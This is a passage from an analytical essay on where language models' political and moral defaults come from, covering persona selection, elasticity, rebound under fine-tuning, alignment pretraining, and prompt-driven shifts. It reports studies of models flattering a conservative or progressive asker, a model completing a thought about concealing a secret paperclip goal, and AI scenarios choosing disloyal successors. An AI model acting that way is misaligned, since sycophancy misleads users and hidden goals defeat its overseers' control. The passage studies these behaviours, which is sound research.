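The effect is generally small, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same side and differ in style or length. To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing answer, and trained models to prefer one side. On immigration, DPO moved the smaller Llama strongly toward support when they rewarded support, by 0.53 on their measure of change, but only part of the way toward opposition when they rewarded opposition. SimPO had a modest effect and PPO almost none, because PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. With a weaker penalty, PPO produced larger changes.

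A developer could therefore use preference training to change a model's politics, but training on the standard datasets mostly doesn't. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so it doesn't measure how much the base models contributed. It does show that training on ordinary example answers easily overrode whatever they contributed on immigration, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

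### Inside one model

Questionnaires and written answers show only a model's output. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied what happens to political information inside Llama 3.1 8B when post-training makes its answers more neutral. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Tam fed the post-trained model 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell Republican from Democratic tweets by their activations at layer 18 of 32. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would correctly tell which was which about 93.5 percent of the time.

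The probe's weights define a direction ω in activation space. A text with activation *h* gets a partisan score of *h* · ω, which is positive if the text resembles Republican tweets and negative if it resembles Democratic ones. Tam computed this score for 84 unfinished sentences in both the base and the post-trained model. Most of the sentences were about politics, history or science, but some, such as one about cooking steak, had no obvious political content.

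The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the post-trained model's from −0.011 to 0.388. The base model's range depends heavily on one sentence, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, which scored almost five standard deviations above that model's average. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to a single outlier, fell from 0.235 to 0.07, so post-training still reduced the spread by more than a factor of three.

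The text changed in a similar way. The base model continued the Heritage Foundation sentence in the foundation's voice and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". It wrote that abortion access is "a right, not a privilege" but that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The base model therefore wrote from whichever political side the opening words suggested. The post-trained model described each organization in the third person, listed arguments for and against abortion access and explained what Medicare for All would do. The two models gave much the same advice on cooking a steak.

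Tam cautions that the probe's direction came from the post-trained model, so a base model's score along it doesn't reliably measure how partisan the text is. Some of the base model's wide spread could have nothing to do with party. A probe trained on the base model's activations would settle this, but Tam didn't train one. The continuations are better evidence that the base model produced partisan text, although they are only examples.

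Even in the post-trained model, the score needs careful interpretation. Nearly all the model's scores were on the Republican (positive) side, although its text was balanced. Tam traced about two thirds of the average score to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Much of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal, list-like writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

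That feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a small number of active features from a large dictionary, in this case 64 out of 32,768. Tam identified five features with recognizable partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive legislation. All five were occasionally active in the base model but stayed at zero on all 84 sentences in the post-trained model.

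Tam then used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activation while the model writes, to test whether such features could still influence the text. When Tam added the anti-Biden feature, the base model continued a sentence on federal diversity programmes by calling them "a joke", while the post-trained model described what the programmes were designed to do. When Tam added the progressive feature, the base model advocated for the programmes and the post-trained model again described them.

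Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the text the model writes. The results show only that steering a single feature at these strengths doesn't make the post-trained model partisan. Tam also notes that the partisan score shifted by the same amount in both models, but this follows from arithmetic, since adding a fixed direction to any activation changes its product with ω by a fixed amount. In earlier work that Tam describes, steering the same post-trained model along the whole direction ω did produce partisan text, sometimes for the opposite side from the one intended. So post-training seems to weaken the connection, or make it harder to reach, rather than cut it.

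### Can both hypotheses be partly right?

One interpretation of these results together is that pretraining teaches a model a range of political positions and which arguments and phrases go together, while post-training selects one position and makes the model express it more consistently. On this account, a base model can write a convincing party platform for either side, and the developer's examples determine what the model writes after post-training when nobody has asked for a side.

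Several findings fit this account well. Llama 3.1 8B took different sides on different prompts before post-training and kept to one balanced style afterwards. The base models on the voter survey mixed liberal and conservative answers, and their post-trained versions mostly gave liberal ones. Bhatia and colleagues got different stances from the same base model by changing the examples. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar outside party politics, using questions based on the World Values Survey. In the three pairs of base and post-trained models the paper plotted, post-training narrowed the spread of a model's answers and moved their centre. The centre moved almost straight toward the human average for Qwen, but in a considerably different direction for earlier Llama models.

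This account does not easily explain the results on consistency. Osman and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same verdict on a politician's post across five wordings of the question. Post-training raised agreement for Llama, from 56.9 to 61.7 percent, but lowered it for Gemma, from 60.8 to 49.5 percent, and slightly for Qwen. The decline came largely from neutral answers, which post-trained models give more often, but not for every wording. When neutral and unsure answers were excluded, agreement rose for Llama and Qwen and stayed almost level for Gemma. Post-training may make a model less likely to contradict itself without making it more predictable whether the model will take a side.

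It is also unclear which behaviour post-training favours. On the voter survey it appears to favour a position near the strong Democrats, while in Tam's open-ended prompts it favours presenting several sides. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forced-choice questions. Aldahoul and colleagues partly tested this by giving five newer models real political questions that people had put to ChatGPT and having three other language models judge the answers. Between 64 and 80 percent of the answers were neutral, but liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 17.6 to 2.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 20.4 to 13.4 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, and they may share the lean they were used to detect. Still, forced-choice questions seem to exaggerate the lean rather than create it.

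The combined account has the most trouble explaining why base models lean the same way as their post-trained versions, as Llama 3.1 70B did on the 2022 survey and the OLMo 3 base model did across the eight policy issues. If pretraining supplied only a range of views, there would be no reason to expect this. The account fits these results better if pretraining supplies a range weighted toward one side and post-training usually amplifies that lean. This would help explain why competing developers' models end up with similar views, but similar post-training would explain that too, and none of these studies separates the two explanations.

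The revised account predicts that, if the training examples for both sides are equally good, a base model will need fewer of them to move toward the position more common in its pretraining text than toward the less common one. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO experiment comes close to testing this. Support was easier to strengthen than opposition, but the starting lean came from earlier example answers rather than from pretraining. Someone could run the same experiment on OLMo 3's base model, whose corpus Ceron and colleagues have already measured. A more direct test would change the political balance of the pretraining text and keep the post-training fixed, as researchers have already done with text about AI systems.

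## What it would mean for the consensus to be an attractor

Calling the consensus an attractor means claiming that a model's lean toward mainstream values would return after being removed. This is a stronger claim than saying that models have that lean, or that it is hard to remove, and it needs different evidence. Even if pretraining does produce the lean, how hard it is to remove and whether it would return are still open questions.

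### Default, prior and attractor

A researcher finds a model's default view by asking it a question in neutral wording, preferably in several formats. The answers don't show what it would take to change that view.

A prior is the weight a model gives to each possible behaviour before it sees particular evidence. A researcher can measure it by adding evidence for a different behaviour, such as instructions or training examples, until the model's answers change. Two models can have the same default behaviour but different priors. For example, both might support legal abortion by default, but one might switch after a sentence of instructions and the other only after ten pages.

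An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. To test whether the consensus is one, a researcher measures a model's default view, fine-tunes the model until it states a different view, then trains it further on something else and checks whether the default comes back. The result depends on the further training, so a claim that models "return" is incomplete without a description of it. If there is none, the weights don't change and the model keeps its new view. Further training on mainstream opinions would make almost any model give mainstream answers again. The informative test uses material that favours neither view, such as programming exercises. Ideally, the researcher would also push one copy of the model left and another right, since both should drift back toward the consensus if it is an attractor.

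Deleting a system prompt also restores the model's default behavior, but this isn't evidence of an attractor. The prompt never changed the weights, so deleting it only removed the disturbance.

The consensus is an attractor if a model moved away from it tends to return, even if the model was easy to move, as a light ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A strong prior toward the consensus makes a model hard to move, but doesn't imply that it will return.

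### Updating on who is speaking

The persona selection model explains how a prior could be strong. Marks and colleagues argue that a base model can already enact many characters, so each training example is evidence about which of them the Assistant is. To predict how training on a reply *y* to a request *x* will affect the model, they suggest asking what sort of character would write *y* in response to *x*.

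Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to write that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training examples are evidence about when the Assistant lives as well as which words it uses.

In the strictest version of this idea, a model assigns a probability to each hypothesis about who is speaking, and fine-tuning updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses, the rule is:

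new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speaker is either an ordinary assistant or a partisan columnist, and that the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the assistant. A user writes a prompt that is 20 times as likely if the columnist is speaking. The odds fall to 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1, so the probability of the assistant is about 83 percent. The columnist is now about 17 times as probable as before, but most answers still come from the ordinary assistant.

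Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on examples that the columnist is only 1.1 times as likely as the assistant to write. One example barely changes the odds, but the ratios multiply. After 49 examples the combined ratio is 1.1⁴⁹, or about 107, so the odds of assistant to columnist are 99 to 107, and the columnist is slightly more probable.

This imaginary model has a strong prior but no restoring force. If its owner then trains it on a thousand programming exercises that both characters would answer the same way, each likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 107. Getting back to 99 to 1 would take 49 equally strong examples in favour of the ordinary assistant. So even if the persona selection model is entirely right, it gives no reason to expect the mainstream default to return by itself.

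There is some direct evidence that models update within a context. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to each token of a text written in character. With an ordinary prompt, the opening tokens were much less probable than with a prompt that matched the role, and the difference shrank over the next several dozen tokens. We would expect this if the model began with most of its probability on the Assistant and shifted it to the other character as evidence accumulated, though the paper presents this interpretation as speculative.

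The strict version does not easily explain some other results. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on third-person stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits and behaviours to the Assistant. The stories give no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, so a careful Bayesian reader would have little reason to change their beliefs about it. The paper suggests that models use overlapping internal representations for human characters and the Assistant, so changing one could change the other without any inference about who is speaking.

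Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user says they will flip a coin, then give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if it lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The user's message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many variants, the base model gave each result a probability of around 50 percent. Learning more about the Assistant's character shouldn't change anyone's prediction of a fair coin, so post-training must have done something besides updating the model on who the Assistant is.

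### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes something closer to a restoring force, called elasticity. This is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to move back toward its pretraining distribution under further training. The argument treats language models as programs that compress text.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. A standard compression method uses −log₂ *p* bits to encode a token that the model gave probability *p*, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length. A lower rate means better prediction, so the rate can serve as a proxy for the loss that training reduces.

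The theorem concerns three datasets:

- *D*₁ is the large one, such as the pretraining data.
- *D*₂ is the smaller one, such as the data used to align the model with its developer's wishes.
- *D*₃ is a still smaller "perturbation", such as later fine-tuning data.

Write |*D*| for the size of a dataset. Then *k* = |*D*₁|/|*D*₂| is much greater than 1, and *l* = |*D*₃|/|*D*₂| is much less than 1. Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a branching tree of possible responses, which a model of limited size can learn only down to a certain depth. For dataset *i*, the normalized compression rate γᵢ is log *M* minus the ordinary compression rate, where *M* is the number of end points in the tree cut off at that depth. They assume that the probabilities at the end points follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are much larger than the rest, and derive:

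dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*), with both derivatives greater than zero

Θ means that the two sides differ by at most a constant factor for large *k*. As the perturbation grows, the model's rate on the alignment data therefore changes about *k* times as fast as its rate on the pretraining data. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the effect on the alignment data is roughly a thousand times greater.

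Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Stiffness corresponds to dataset size, and stretch corresponds to the change in distance between the model's distribution and the dataset's.

The theorem supports this picture less well than it first appears to, partly because of a problem with the sign. Ji and colleagues treat a smaller normalized rate as better compression, so they read a rise as a worse fit to both datasets. But they define the normalized rate as log *M* minus a quantity that is lower when compression is better, so a rise means a better fit.

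The theorem also doesn't account for the order of training. It describes one model that compresses all three datasets together, whereas someone who fine-tunes a finished model doesn't show it the pretraining corpus again. The corpus can influence fine-tuning only through the weights it has already shaped, and the theorem doesn't describe how those weights respond to new data. Nor does it show that the model would return to what it learned in pretraining. A model could lose its alignment training quickly while moving toward the new data rather than back toward the pretraining data.

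The formal definition of elasticity requires less than an attractor does. A model counts as elastic if some simple operation, with a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it, brings it back close to its state before alignment. Someone may choose that dataset specifically to reverse the alignment, so a model could meet the definition even if it never moves back under neutral training.

### The evidence for resistance and rebound

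Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, which they call resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so training it further away from that distribution should be harder than training it back. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved a version after each third of the data. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training backwards had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

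The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different target text. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training on those answers would have a lower loss even without any pull toward pretraining. The paper doesn't report a control for this.

Rebound means that the further a model is trained in one direction, the faster it falls back when the training reverses. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. The models with more positive training started out better but declined faster with a small amount of negative data, after which the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

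A pull toward the pretraining distribution would explain why scores fell quickly and then more slowly as the models approached their old state. But the second round of training could explain this without any pull. Its examples were the opposite of the first round's, so training on them would push the models in the other direction, and learning curves often flatten once a model has learned most of what it can from its examples. The models with more positive training also ended up with worse scores than the others after the negative examples. A pull toward a shared state would make the scores meet, but doesn't by itself explain why they would cross.

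Ji and colleagues also reversed the order for the film reviews, training on negative examples before positive ones, and still saw a rebound. This means the rebound isn't just a result of models unlearning good behaviour more easily than bad. Neither experiment measured political or moral opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

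### The trace of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of rebound. They divide the effect of each training step into a driving force, which depends on the new examples, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current probabilities. In the simplest case of their theory, the rebound force is:

−π⁺*Q*⁺ + π⁻*Q*⁻

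Here π⁺ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer and π⁻ is the probability that it doesn't. *Q*⁺ and *Q*⁻ measure how little the wording varies within each kind of answer, and are close to 1 if the model almost always uses the same words. If *Q*⁺ and *Q*⁻ are equal, the force pushes π⁺ toward one half.

The pretraining distribution doesn't appear in this formula. Supervised training lowers the probability of what the model currently predicts and raises the probability of what the examples contain, so it works against whatever the model does most. This would produce a rebound after almost any one-sided fine-tuning, even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretraining distribution.

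Huang and colleagues found the predicted symmetry, with misaligned states as unstable as aligned ones. They trained small base models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, using 8,192 examples each time. In a second version, they trained the models on harmful advice and then on good advice. Both the safe and the harmful models moved rapidly back to their starting level when the training reversed, however long the first round had lasted.

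The researchers also tried a second round of training that had nothing to do with safety, using Alpaca, the set of instructions and answers described earlier. Models lost their safety training under this too, and faster if that training had consisted of one repeated refusal rather than varied ones. But Huang and colleagues had already trained every model on Alpaca before the first round, to teach it to follow instructions. The second round therefore repeated the training that had produced the starting state, so it was not the neutral test that an attractor has to pass. Alpaca's examples may also be evidence for a character who does whatever the user asks.

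Their most important finding for the attractor question is that the return was incomplete. They took models whose behaviour had come back to the starting level and measured the probability those models assigned to the text from the first round. In one series with safe answers, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the original model, −1.152 in a model that had lost the effect of 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 in one that had lost the effect of 1,024 steps. The probability per token therefore rose from about 25 percent in the original model to about 35 percent in the last.

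The models also relearned the first behaviour faster if they had originally trained on it for longer. So a model could behave as it did before fine-tuning and still be much easier to push in the same direction again. As Huang and colleagues note, this is compatible with elasticity, but a pull toward pretraining alone doesn't explain it. The two-character example above doesn't explain it either, because 49 examples for the columnist followed by 49 against would restore the original odds exactly.

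Some of the measured difference between the original model and the others may come from the second round of training, since the original model had gone through neither round. The steady increase in the difference with the length of the first round is better evidence that the first round left a trace. That increase appeared in all three repetitions for safe answers and film reviews, but the results for harmful advice were noisier.

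### Benign training that moves models backwards

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of movement toward pretraining in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 harmless examples, selected in different ways from about 15,000. They then measured each model's distance from its pretrained and aligned versions using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ.

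Examples with large gradients produce large changes to the weights. Compared with training on examples with moderate gradients, training on these left Llama closer to its pretrained version (a distance of 0.51 rather than 0.68) and farther from its aligned version (0.14 rather than 0.06). Qwen showed the same pattern, and attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded more often on the models trained on large-gradient examples.

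This suggests that harmless training can move a model toward its pretraining distribution, but that whether it does depends heavily on the data. A general pull should depend less on the data. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where a post-trained assistant would normally write much more. KL divergence measures differences in style as well as values, so the models might have moved toward pretraining partly by becoming terse.

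Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back toward the pretrained ones. They found a weak tendency in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers, and they call the analysis preliminary.

### Changing the text about AI

None of these experiments varied the content of the pretraining corpus, so they can't show how that content affects what comes later. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents.

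The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary mix. For the filtered model, the researchers replaced documents that mentioned AI or hostile nonhuman minds, about 9 percent of the web text, with other documents. The remaining two models trained on the ordinary mix plus synthetic stories, articles and papers, which made up about 1 percent of the total. In one model's synthetic documents, the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's, they considered a bad option and chose a good one.

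The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often, in percent, the base models chose the bad action when prompted to act as an AI assistant.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios matched by synthetic documents | Held-back scenarios |
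|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to scenarios they weren't written for, while the extra bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. The comparison with the filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes these models choose worse, although the filter also removed much harmless text about technology. Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each mix, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

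The models then went through identical post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This didn't erase the influence of pretraining. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice in 34 percent of the matched scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model that had seen extra good examples. Seeing the good examples throughout training added little. A model that saw them only in the final 1 percent of training reached 15.2 percent after post-training, close to the 13.2 percent for one that saw them from the start.

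The model with extra bad examples made more bad choices than the unfiltered model before post-training but, unexpectedly, fewer afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

The researchers then ran something close to the neutral test. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and measured their choices repeatedly during this training. If pretraining acted as an attractor, each model should have drifted back toward its level before post-training. None did, and all four generally stayed at the level they had reached by the end of post-training. Tice and colleagues report no evidence of elasticity in this setting.

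This is what the invented example predicts, since programming exercises favour neither character. It is also the best evidence here against a general restoring force, because the training was long and its content had little to do with the behaviour. Larger models might still drift back, or other kinds of neutral text might have a different effect. The good prior also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

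### Where a return would lead

If larger models do turn out to be elastic, they would be pulled toward the pretraining corpus as a whole. That corpus contains a great deal that isn't mainstream, including cruelty, propaganda and fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Ji and colleagues treat elasticity as a danger because, in their experiments, models that moved back toward pretraining lost the training that made their answers safe.

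Fictional AI systems are a particular problem, because a model that has learned it is an AI may draw on them. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about concealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded that goal. If a model returned to the picture of AI in its pretraining data, it might become more like such characters and less like an average member of the public.

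Political opinions raise a similar difficulty. Tam's base model wrote as a conservative after one opening and as a progressive after another, and its post-trained version described both sides. A partisan chatbot that drifted all the way back to its pretrained behavior would write in this range of voices again, and might lean slightly toward whatever was more common in its corpus. But it would probably lose much of the tendency to present several sides, which seems to come mostly from post-training.

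A defender of the attractor claim could reply that the relevant comparison is with how a base model behaves when the context calls for an assistant, rather than with the whole corpus, and that the assistants in the corpus might be quite conventional. Tice and colleagues call this narrower distribution the "alignment prior", meaning the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when acting as a particular character.

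The reply has some support. Marks and colleagues describe work that found a direction in models' activations that tracks how much the current character resembles the Assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent assistant-like human characters, and the Assistant lies close to helpful professionals. A return to *that* part of the pretraining distribution could well restore polite and conventional answers. But the same work found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, can make a post-trained model drift away from the Assistant, so even within a conversation the pull isn't always toward that character.

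The assistant-like part of the corpus is also changing. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots already appears to influence the characters current models enact. If that continues, a model that returned to its pretraining would increasingly pick up the habits of earlier assistants, including the opinions and reticence their developers gave them.

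## How far a prompt can move a model's stated views

Most people who want different answers from a model write a prompt instead of retraining it. Claim 3 was that a thin prompt can't overturn the default view. Prompts range roughly from thin to thick:

- a label, such as "right-authoritarian"
- a described person, with a job, a background and perhaps some opinions
- a cue about who is asking, from which the model may guess what answer that person would like
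- many examples of the kind of writing or answer the user wants
- a long conversation, in which every message adds to the context

The order isn't strict, since a cue about the asker can be as short as a label.

A prompt can also change a model's stated answer without making the model represent the requested view accurately or consistently. Suppose the diocese tells its chatbot to answer as a Catholic bishop, and the chatbot now opposes abortion. If it also defends the death penalty, which the Church opposes, it is describing a stereotyped American conservative rather than faithfully representing a bishop's views. If it returns to its usual answers when the conversation turns to immigration, the change hasn't lasted beyond the topic associated with the prompt. Most studies measure only the stated answer.

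### Labels and described people

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people. These people had short, mostly apolitical descriptions, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. Most of the scores stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but the larger models' scores were more spread out. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each covered between 14 and 35 percent of the compass's area, compared with 37 to 49 percent for the three with 70 billion or more.

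The researchers then added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table shows the average change in points, on axes from −10 to +10. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or toward authoritarianism.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | social | "Left-libertarian": economic | social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.4 | +2.7 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
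| Zephyr 7B | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.6 | +1.4 | +2.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.5 | +3.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.7 | +7.2 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.2 | +6.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.6 | +6.9 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

A single label therefore moved the large models about 5 points on one axis and 7 on the other. They moved more than the small models, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models held their defaults more firmly. However, Bernardelle and colleagues warn that seven models are too few to establish a general rule about size. The left-libertarian label had less effect on the large models, which were already on that side. It moved three of the small models to the right on economics, perhaps because "libertarian" in American writing usually means support for free markets, but the study doesn't test this.

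*Navigating the digital spectrum* looks more closely at whether models follow the assigned view on each question. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. They assigned each model five political personas, using either a short label or a description several sentences long, and varied the wording and layout of the prompt 300 times. The longer descriptions pushed the larger models further toward the extremes but made no difference to models below 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, +6.94 as a believer in laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist.

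The persona that combined left-wing economics with authoritarian social views worked much less well. Debevc and colleagues counted how often a model's most likely answer pointed in the assigned direction, which random answers would do half the time. The smallest model was at chance throughout. The others averaged 74 percent on economic items but only 48 percent on social ones. The models hardly ever refused to answer. Rather than refusing, Gemma 3 27B, for example, disagreed with "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitating offenders and addressing the social conditions behind crime.

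When the same model played a right-wing authoritarian, it gave authoritarian answers on about 81 percent of the social items, compared with 53 percent when it played a left-wing one. The gap may exist because the training text contains few authoritarian leftists, or because post-training interferes. The questionnaire could also be at fault, since one of its social items asserts racial superiority, which many communist officials would have rejected even while jailing their opponents.

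The centrist persona is more revealing about defaults, because Gemma 3 27B gave much the same answers under it, only more mildly. The model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61 percent of economic items by default and on 21 percent as a centrist. But 64 percent of its economic answers still leaned left, compared with 71 percent by default, and its social answers were just as libertarian.

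The content of a description seems to matter more than its length. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) had models recommend a party to simulated Japanese voters. Stating the voter's policy positions swung the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender, region and other demographic details changed them by 0.5 to 7. All five models in the main study sent voters with left-leaning positions to the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held identical positions on the issues in question. The prompt therefore determined the side of politics but not the specific party, and Miyazaki and Hall trace the choice of party to the information available to the models.

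### Deference to the person asking

The prompts in the studies above assign the model a view or ask it for advice suited to a described voter. A user can also change the answers by saying who they are. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put political survey questions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In one condition, they began the prompt with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

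The models' usual answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions that most divide the American parties. After the conservative sentence, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, below half for all six models. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 percent. On the researchers' main measure, the average move to the right was eight times as large as the move to the left, partly because the models had little room to move further left.

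Törnberg and Schimmel also tested one-sentence introductions from an ordinary American, a student and a retiree, none of whom revealed a party. On the 30 most partisan questions, they measured how far each introduction moved the answers away from those of Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conservative introduction moved them by 0.47. None of the others moved them by more than 0.035, about a thirteenth as far.

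The researchers explain this as deference to the asker. They asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. Without any cue about the asker, the models named the Democratic option 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative one. When the models were asked to describe the unnamed asker, 94 percent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. On this view, part of the left lean in earlier studies comes from models fitting their answers to an imagined academic asker.

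Imagining an academic can't explain most of the lean, though. If it did, a prompt about a retiree who got the survey in the mail, who is presumably not an academic, should have removed much of the lean. It shifted the answers by only 0.032. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models further left by default tended to move further right after the conservative cue (r = 0.80), which they interpret as accommodation rather than fixed ideology. This is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. Also, if every model ended up in a similar place after the cue, those that started further left would have moved further whatever the reason.

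It is also unclear whether the models treated the sentence as information about the user or as an instruction to answer like a conservative, though probably both played a part. The forced-choice format matters too. In Timoneda's more natural conversations, where users revealed their politics through small talk, five of the six systems expressed the same position on climate change and Nazism to every user, though all six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

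### Examples from another century

The persona selection model suggests that examples are evidence about who is speaking. If so, many examples should change a model more than a single example does. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tried this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). They wanted modern models to write as people did between 1905 and 1914. Current politics has no ready label for that persona.

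The researchers gave GPT-4o a passage from a book of the period, stated the year, and asked for a continuation in the same style. They supplied twenty examples in some runs and only one in others. Another model, trained to estimate when a text was published, dated most of GPT-4o's continuations to the twenty-first century.

The researchers compared methods by measuring the divergence between the estimated dates of real and generated passages, where zero means the two distributions match. The divergence was 0.310 with one example in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples did not help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about two thousand passages.

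A model could hold the opinions of 1913 and express them in modern prose, so dating the style isn't enough. The researchers also chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus, and places outside Europe, which they tended to describe in racial generalizations. They turned the passages into questions and answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 200 at a time, for $29.50. Expert readers then saw the original passage beside three model answers and had to pick the original:

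| Source | Share of readers' choices |
|---|---|
| Original passage | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 4% |

Cheaply fine-tuning a smaller model therefore produced more convincing text than prompting a larger one, but readers could still often identify the real text. Some prompted answers were recognizable as simulations because they included disclaimers that a fact was not yet known in 1914. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text, as was done for talkie and the other historical models.

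GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model may well do better. Post-training may also have made GPT-4o worse at imitation than its base model. Readers judged facts, style and attitudes together, so the test doesn't isolate values. Still, writers in 1913 differed from the model's default in thousands of small ways, and the twenty examples covered very few of them.

### Drift over a conversation

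A prompt that gives a model a role may leave much of the Assistant in place. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had it answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role. They averaged the activations for each role, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

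*v* = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the other roles)

The projection of an activation onto *v* measures how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. Personas of reviewers, consultants and analysts lie near the Assistant's end, and those of bards, hermits and ghosts lie near the other.

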